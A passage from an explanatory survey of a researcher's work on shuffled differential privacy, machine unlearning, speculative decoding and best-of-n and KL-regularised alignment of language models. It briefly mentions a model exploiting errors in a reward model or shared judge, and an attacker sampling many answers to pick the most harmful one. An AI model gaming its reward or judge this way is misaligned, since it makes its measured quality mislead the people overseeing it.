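In the proof, other people's randomised answers help hide the answer of the person under attack. Each one behaves like a draw from that person's distribution with probability e^(−ε₀). At ε₀ = 0.5, about 607,000 answers out of a million do so.

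The new bound on total privacy loss was 8 times smaller than the best earlier one for 100,000 rounds with a million people and ε₀ = 0.5. It was at least 10 times smaller for 10,000 rounds with ε₀ = 3 and a random sample of people in each round. The sharper analysis lets the algorithm's operator run more rounds within the same privacy limit, though the algorithm leaks as much as before. *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2022) has since improved the bounds.

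### Deleting data from a trained model

Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR let people ask for the deletion of their data, but it is unclear whether this covers models trained on those data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered a company to delete models and algorithms as well as user data. Retraining a model without the deleted data would remove their influence, but it takes a lot of computation and requires keeping the whole training set.

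Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, a team of four that included Suresh, defined unlearning by comparison with retraining. Let S be the training data, U the data to delete, A the training algorithm, Ā the deletion algorithm and T(S) any extra statistics the owner stores. For every set W of possible models, the definition requires

Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Ā(∅, A(S∖U), T(S∖U)) ∈ W] + δ,

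and the same with the two probabilities swapped. An observer then can't reliably tell whether the owner deleted U or never had it.

A deletion method also has to leave a useful model. The *deletion capacity* is the largest number of samples the owner can delete, whichever ones people choose, while keeping the expected loss on new data within 0.01 of the best possible. Suppose the model is the average of 1,000 coin flips, 500 of them heads, with heads counting as 1. The owner can remove any flip exactly by simple arithmetic. But if 167 people withdraw, all with heads, the average drops just below 0.4 and the excess squared loss passes 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues proved that for some problems the deletion capacity is limited to a fixed fraction of the data, even if the owner keeps all the remaining samples.

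Their algorithm is for *convex* losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. After training, the owner stores the Hessian, a d × d table that describes the curvature of the loss at the trained model. Deletion then takes three steps:

1. Subtract the deleted samples' contribution from the Hessian.
2. Use the corrected Hessian and the deleted samples' gradients to estimate where retraining would have ended up, and move the model there.
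3. Add enough random noise to hide the remaining error.

Deleting m of n samples moves the best model by an amount proportional to m/n, but the estimate in step 2 misses the retrained model by only about m²/n². For 1 per cent of the data, that is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. A differentially private method ignores which samples people want to delete, so its noise has to cover the whole shift. The effect of noise on the loss grows with √d, which leads to these guarantees:

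- with differential privacy alone, m is at least about nε/√(d log(e^ε/δ));
- with the unlearning algorithm, m is at least c × n√ε/(d log(1/δ))^(1/4), where c depends on the loss.

The ratio between the two capacities grows with the number of parameters. If we count only n and d, a million samples and 10,000 parameters give a capacity of 10,000 with differential privacy and 100,000 with unlearning. With the same number of samples and 100 million parameters, the capacities are 100 and 10,000.

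Huang and Canonne proved in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) that no method that stores only the model can beat the √d rate, so the advantage does depend on the stored statistics. They also pointed out that such statistics are a privacy risk. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) improved on the d^(1/4) rate with a capacity proportional to n√α, where α is the permitted excess loss. At α = 0.01, that is about a tenth of the data, whatever the number of parameters.

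### Do the guarantees extend to neural networks?

The 2021 algorithm doesn't work for large neural networks. It needs the Hessian, which would take about 1.8 petabytes of memory for the 21-million-parameter Transformer. The proof also doesn't apply, because the losses of such networks aren't convex.

A network that fits its training data perfectly poses a more basic problem. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) considers models with enough parameters to do this. At a perfect fit, the loss on every sample is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero, including those of the samples to delete. Step 2 of the 2021 algorithm then leaves the model unchanged, and step 3 only adds noise. Any method that relies on these gradients has the same problem.

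Retraining also no longer provides a clear target, because many models, including the original, fit the remaining data perfectly. Block and colleagues therefore aim for the simplest model that fits those data. They search for simpler models by changing the parameters in directions that, to a first approximation, leave predictions on the remaining data unchanged. Their method beat existing ones in three sets of experiments, but it needs access to some of the remaining data. The impossibility result applies only to models that fit their data perfectly, which large language models generally don't do with their pretraining text, so the lack of convexity is the more relevant obstacle for them.

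Guarantees for nonconvex losses are uncommon, though *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) provides one. A review, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), concludes that most of the theory still concerns convex problems with few parameters, and that the fundamental limits of unlearning are largely unknown.

Storing less information makes deletion harder still. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies deletion using only the trained model and the samples to forget. Different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, if the "model" is the largest number in the data, {3, 5} and {4, 5} both give 5. After deleting 5, the right answer is 3 in one case and 4 in the other, and there is no way to tell which from the model alone. A model that has to support such deletions may therefore need to memorise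 more than it would in ordinary training.

### Is matching a retrained model the right goal?

Sekhari later helped develop a weaker definition in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan, 2025). The paper gives the example of an owner who trains on a small random subset of the data and discards the rest. If someone in the subset asks for deletion, the owner retrains on the rest of the subset. This fails the 2021 definition, because retraining from scratch would mean drawing a new, full-sized subset, but nothing left in the system reveals anything about the deleted person.

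The weaker definition protects against an attacker who can see everything the system still stores, but not data it has discarded. It allowed Lu and colleagues to delete data exactly from linear classifiers without storing the whole dataset, which is impossible under the usual definition of exact unlearning. This seems a reasonable trade as long as the owner has discarded the data and no copy survives in a backup.

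In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) reject retraining as the standard altogether. They want guarantees about a model's output, such as a limit on how often it reveals private information. One of their arguments is that a tiny change in a model's parameters can greatly change its output. That is a good objection to measuring the distance between parameters, but not to the 2021 definition, which compares the probabilities of every set of models. If those probabilities are close, so are the probabilities of any given output.

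Their stronger point is that a retrained model can still produce the unwanted material, because it can generalise from other data. An owner can also forge a training record to make it look as if a deletion took place. How much the retrained model's output matters depends on why the data were deleted. Someone who withdraws consent wants the data out of the model even if it never repeats them, while someone worried about exposure wants the material kept out of the output, wherever the model learned it.

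Suresh's later work on forgetting is closer to the second aim. In *Concept Forgetting via Label Annealing*, Panda, Suresh and colleagues (2025) try to remove an undesired concept that a trained classifier has picked up from biased or noisy data, such as a habit of recognising cows by the grass behind them. A concept like this may be spread over thousands of images, so deleting a few samples wouldn't remove it. Their method anneals, or gradually adjusts, the training labels, and they report that it preserves high accuracy.

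## What has Suresh's work contributed to decoding and aligning language models?

The language models in Suresh's federated learning work had to fit on a phone. From 2023, Suresh's papers also cover models far too large for a phone. These models generate text slowly, and their answers often need to be adjusted to match people's preferences.

### Drafting and checking

A large language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a complete run of the model. But a single run can score several tokens of an existing text in about the same time, because the chips do many calculations in parallel. *Speculative decoding*, which Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias proposed in 2022, uses this parallelism. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, the large model scores them all in one run, and an acceptance rule determines how many to keep.

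The small model gives a token x probability p(x), and the large model gives it q(x). The rule keeps x with probability min(1, q(x)/p(x)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens for which q(x) exceeds p(x), with probabilities proportional to q(x) − p(x).

*Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding* (Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tokens, A and B. The small model gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3, while the large model gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. The rule always keeps a drafted B and keeps a drafted A half the time, so A comes out with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Every rejected A is replaced with B, which raises B's probability to 2/3. The output therefore has exactly the large model's distribution, and a worse small model would slow the process without changing that distribution.

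### Several drafts at once

*SpecTr* (Sun, Beirami and colleagues, 2023), to which Ziteng Sun and Suresh contributed equally, has the small model write several drafts to raise the chance that one is acceptable. Applying the usual rule to each draft in turn would break the guarantee. Suppose the small model always proposes heads and the large model is a fair coin. The rule keeps each proposal half the time, so with two drafts heads would come out 3/4 of the time instead of half the time.

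SpecTr uses a stricter rule, which divides the ratio q(x)/p(x) by a number between 1 and the number of drafts. In the coin example this number is about 1.71, so the rule keeps each draft with probability 0.29. The chance of keeping at least one draft is then 1 − 0.71², or the required 1/2.

The team derived the rule from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while minimising a chosen quantity, in this case the probability that the final token is not among the drafts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two drafts, finding the best rule exactly means solving an optimisation problem with about 10¹⁴ variables. SpecTr's rule takes time roughly proportional to vocabulary size, and its chance of accepting a draft is at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best possible.

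Sun and colleagues tested it with two of Google's PaLM 2 models on 1,000 prompts:

| Method | Drafts | Tokens per draft | Tokens per run of the large model | Speed (ordinary decoding = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding | 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.67 |
| SpecTr | 8 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.08 |
| Speculative decoding | 1 | 8 | 2.9 | 1.56 |
| SpecTr | 8 | 8 | 4.0 | 2.13 |

The paper's main result, a further speed-up of 1.37 times over a single draft, compares the two methods at eight tokens per draft. A single draft works better at four tokens, and SpecTr's best result is only about 1.28 times as fast as that. Eight drafts also take more computation than one, so SpecTr probably suits a system with spare parallel capacity better than a busy server.

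### Checking a whole block

Block verification, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, can accept more tokens from a single draft. In the two-token example, both models give the sequence AB a probability of 2/9, so it never needs to be rejected. The usual rule rejects it half the time because that rule tests A by itself before testing B.

*Block verification* multiplies the ratios q/p along the draft, capping the running product at 1 after each token, so a high ratio at a later token can offset a low one earlier. For AB, the product is 1/2 after A and 1 after B, so the method always keeps both tokens. Over all two-token drafts, the expected number of accepted tokens rises from 10/9 to 11/9. An ideal method using both models' probabilities for every two-token sequence would reach 12/9, but computing them all is impractical for real models.

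Sun and colleagues proved that block verification produces at least as many tokens, on average, in a given number of runs as any other rule that preserves the large model's distribution and fits the standard procedure. On eight datasets, with PaLM 2 models and eight-token drafts, it raised the average speed-up over ordinary decoding from 2.30 times with the usual rule to 2.45 times. The gains ranged from 5.4 to 8.1 per cent and averaged 6.5. They are modest, but the method needs no new model and almost no extra computation.

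Standard speculative decoding preserves the large model's probabilities but not the exact text, so replacing the small model can change a reply even with the same random seed. Suresh's Google profile lists a paper on a variant that avoids this. The two models share random numbers, but each picks its token without information from the other, so the seed and the large model alone determine the output. But the models agree less often. In the two-token example, the guaranteed chance of agreement falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

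### Two ways to align a model

Speculative decoding leaves the large model's distribution unchanged, whereas alignment changes it on purpose. It starts from a *reference model*, which is the model before alignment, and a *reward model*, which scores answers and usually learns to do so from human preferences. If training pursues the score alone, the model may lose other abilities or exploit errors in the reward model. *KL-regularised reinforcement learning* therefore trains a model π to maximise

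E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A larger β means a heavier penalty. The optimal solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two equally likely answers have rewards of 0 and 1, and β is 1, the better answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It requires no further training, but each reply takes about n times as much computation.

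Researchers usually compare such methods by the reward or *win rate* they achieve at a given KL divergence from the reference model. The win rate is how often the aligned model's answer beats the reference model's answer to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win.

### How far best-of-n moves a model

Many papers had calculated the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, including Suresh, proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025) that this formula is only an upper bound.

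The formula comes from ranking the answers. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that a given answer beats. For a random answer from the reference model, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence of this density from the uniform density is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. But u is uniform only if each answer has a negligible probability. When some answers are likely, they recur among the draws, so extra draws change the outcome less.

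Take two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-4 returns the worse one only if all four draws produce it, which has probability 1/16. The true divergence is

(1/16) ln((1/16)/(1/2)) + (15/16) ln((15/16)/(1/2)) = 0.459,

while the formula gives ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.636. With more draws, the true value approaches ln 2, or 0.693. The formula's value keeps growing and reaches 5.9 at n = 1,000.

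The size of the error depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny for most long replies. The error can be much larger for short factual answers. If the answer "Paris" has a probability of 0.72 and the highest reward, the true divergence levels off at ln(1/0.72), or 0.33, while the formula already gives 1.84 at n = 16. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was clearly too high for prompts with predictable answers, even at about 20 draws.

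They also proposed an estimate based on how likely the selected answer was under the reference model. In the two-answer example it gives 0.499, much closer to the truth. They conjecture that the estimate's average is never below the true value. This held in tens of thousands of random trials but remains unproven. Earlier comparisons that relied on the formula could only overstate how far best-of-n moves a model, so the trade-off between win rate and divergence for best-of-n is at least as good as in those comparisons.

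The win rate of best-of-n against the reference model is at most n/(n + 1). Suppose the reference model generates n + 1 answers, and best-of-n picks the best of n of them to compare with the remaining one. Without ties, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the remaining answer wins one time in n + 1. Ties lower the win rate of best-of-n. For best-of-4 the limit is 0.8, but the win rate in the two-answer example is 0.719.

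Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a method that keeps drawing answers until one's reward reaches a threshold. When individual answers are all very unlikely, the threshold method needs only 2.5 draws on average for a win rate of 0.8, compared with four for best-of-n. It therefore uses less computation, but it moves further from the reference model, with a divergence of 0.916 compared with 0.636 for best-of-n.

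*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) also saves computation, by varying n between prompts. In the paper's example, a draw succeeds 95 per cent of the time on one prompt and 5 per cent on another. Giving each prompt 25 draws solves an average of 1.72 of the two prompts. Giving each 10 draws, and then the remaining 30 to whichever is still unsolved, raises the average to 1.87.

### When best-of-n matches reinforcement learning

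In experiments, best-of-n often does at least as well as reinforcement learning at the same divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024), which Suresh co-wrote, gives a theoretical reason for this under two strong assumptions. The model is *memoryless*, so it draws each token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is *linear*, the sum of a fixed score for each token. Under these assumptions, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same probability and the same reward.

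Suppose the answers are m tokens long and reinforcement learning may diverge from the reference model by δ per token. By the theorem, if n = e^(mδ), the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal reinforcement learning solution goes to zero as m grows. Roughly, a sequence whose token frequencies have a divergence of δ from the reference model turns up once in e^(mδ) draws. With that many draws, best-of-n can choose from all the frequencies that reinforcement learning may use, and it too picks those with the highest reward.

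The required number of draws soon becomes impractical as answers get longer. At δ = 0.11, an answer of 10 tokens needs about 3 draws, but one of 100 tokens needs about 60,000. The result also applies only to the divergence per token, so the divergence between whole answers can still grow, though more slowly than their length. But Yang and colleagues found close agreement in cases the theorem doesn't cover. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between the two methods was never above 0.01 for n up to 1,000.

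Two years later, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, which is much closer to how language models work. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, so it can penalise a repeated word but not a conclusion that contradicts something said much earlier. The result also still needs exponentially many draws and holds only as the length goes to infinity.

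Balasundaram and Rameshwar also worked out when the two methods agree exactly for a single step. The reward must be a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of u, the answer's rank, and the range of answers must be continuous. With this reward and d equally likely answers, the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

### Training for the way a model is used

People often train a model with reinforcement learning and then apply best-of-n to its answers. Standard training doesn't take the second step into account. Suppose model X always scores 6, while model Y scores 10 a third of the time and 3 otherwise. X wins two-thirds of comparisons between single answers, but Y wins 80 per cent of the time when the best of four answers from each model is compared.

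Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, a team of 12 that included Suresh, therefore train for the *inference-time win rate*. This applies the same procedure, such as best-of-4, to both the trained model and the reference model before comparing their answers. They proved that for any procedure, some altered reward makes ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning produce the best model. In general, though, calculating that reward requires knowing the best model already, so they developed an approximate method with three steps:

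1. *Calibrate.* Draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the reference model, and replace an answer's raw reward with the share of them that it beats.
2. *Transform.* Apply a function suited to the procedure. For best-of-4 they used e^(10u), where u is the calibrated reward. A rise in u from 0.9 to 1 is then worth about 55 times as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6, so training favours models that are sometimes excellent.
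3. *Train.* Run ordinary reinforcement learning with the new reward.

Calibration puts all prompts on the same scale, because the same raw score from a reward model can mean different things for different prompts. It also makes the transformation easier to choose. If a procedure depends only on how answers rank, and every individual answer is very unlikely under the language model, the win rate and divergence don't depend on which language model or reward model is used. The team could therefore compare transformations on a simple simulated model before training a real one. The calibration is fairly rough, since the paper's error bound for 100 samples is about 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence.

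The same approach can protect against an attacker who asks for many answers and uses the most harmful one. Here, the procedure returns the worst of n answers, and the transformation −e^(−10u) makes training focus on the lowest-ranked answers. The approach doesn't model an attacker who also rewrites the prompt.

In the experiments, PaLM-2 S served as both the language model and the reward model, and a larger PaLM-2 model judged the results. InfAlign improved the best-of-4 win rate over the best competing method by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent on summarising Reddit posts. It improved the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 per cent when the worst of four answers counted.

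The judge matched human preferences about 77 per cent of the time. Balashankar and colleagues point out that human raters often agree with each other less than that, so a better judge may be hard to find. The judge and the reward model came from the same model family and were trained on the same preference datasets, so they may share errors. A model that exploited those errors would look better than it is. The PaLM 2 models date from 2023, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current systems.

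Developers also have to know in advance how they will use the model. Guessing n wrong seems to do little harm, since the transformations for best-of-2 and best-of-4 both beat the competing methods at n = 2, 4 and 32. Switching to a different kind of procedure is a bigger problem, because the practical method covers procedures that select answers by rank, and the team didn't test it with others, such as tree search.

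### Training two models together

Suresh's 2026 work includes a method for training models to solve mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers without a reward model. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, has the model write several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, which often happens when a small model tries hard questions.

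In *CoDistill-GRPO*, Kwon, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a small and a large model at the same time. The small model generates the answers and gets extra reward for text to which the large model also assigns high probability. This amounts to a KL penalty for diverging from the large model rather than from the reference model. The large model is trained on the same answers, with weights that correct for the difference between the two models' probabilities. It doesn't have to generate full answers itself, which is normally the slowest part of training.

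| Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6% | 42.8% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 57.9% |
| CoDistill-GRPO (best version) | 49.9% | 53.7% |
| CoDistill-GRPO, then some ordinary GRPO | – | 57.3% |

The small model clearly benefits, but its 2.7-point gain over GRPO comes from a slightly uneven comparison. CoDistill-GRPO generated 14 answers per question and kept the eight most informative, while GRPO generated eight. An existing method that also learns from a larger model and also generated 14 answers reached 48.3 per cent, 1.6 points below CoDistill-GRPO.

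The large model falls about four points short of ordinary GRPO unless it gets extra training. Each training step took 18 per cent less time, but this excludes the extra training and the additional answers. When Kwon and colleagues included both, the total time spent generating answers was still lower. They suggest adding speculative decoding next, because training the two models together makes their distributions more alike, which could let the large model accept more of the small model's drafts.
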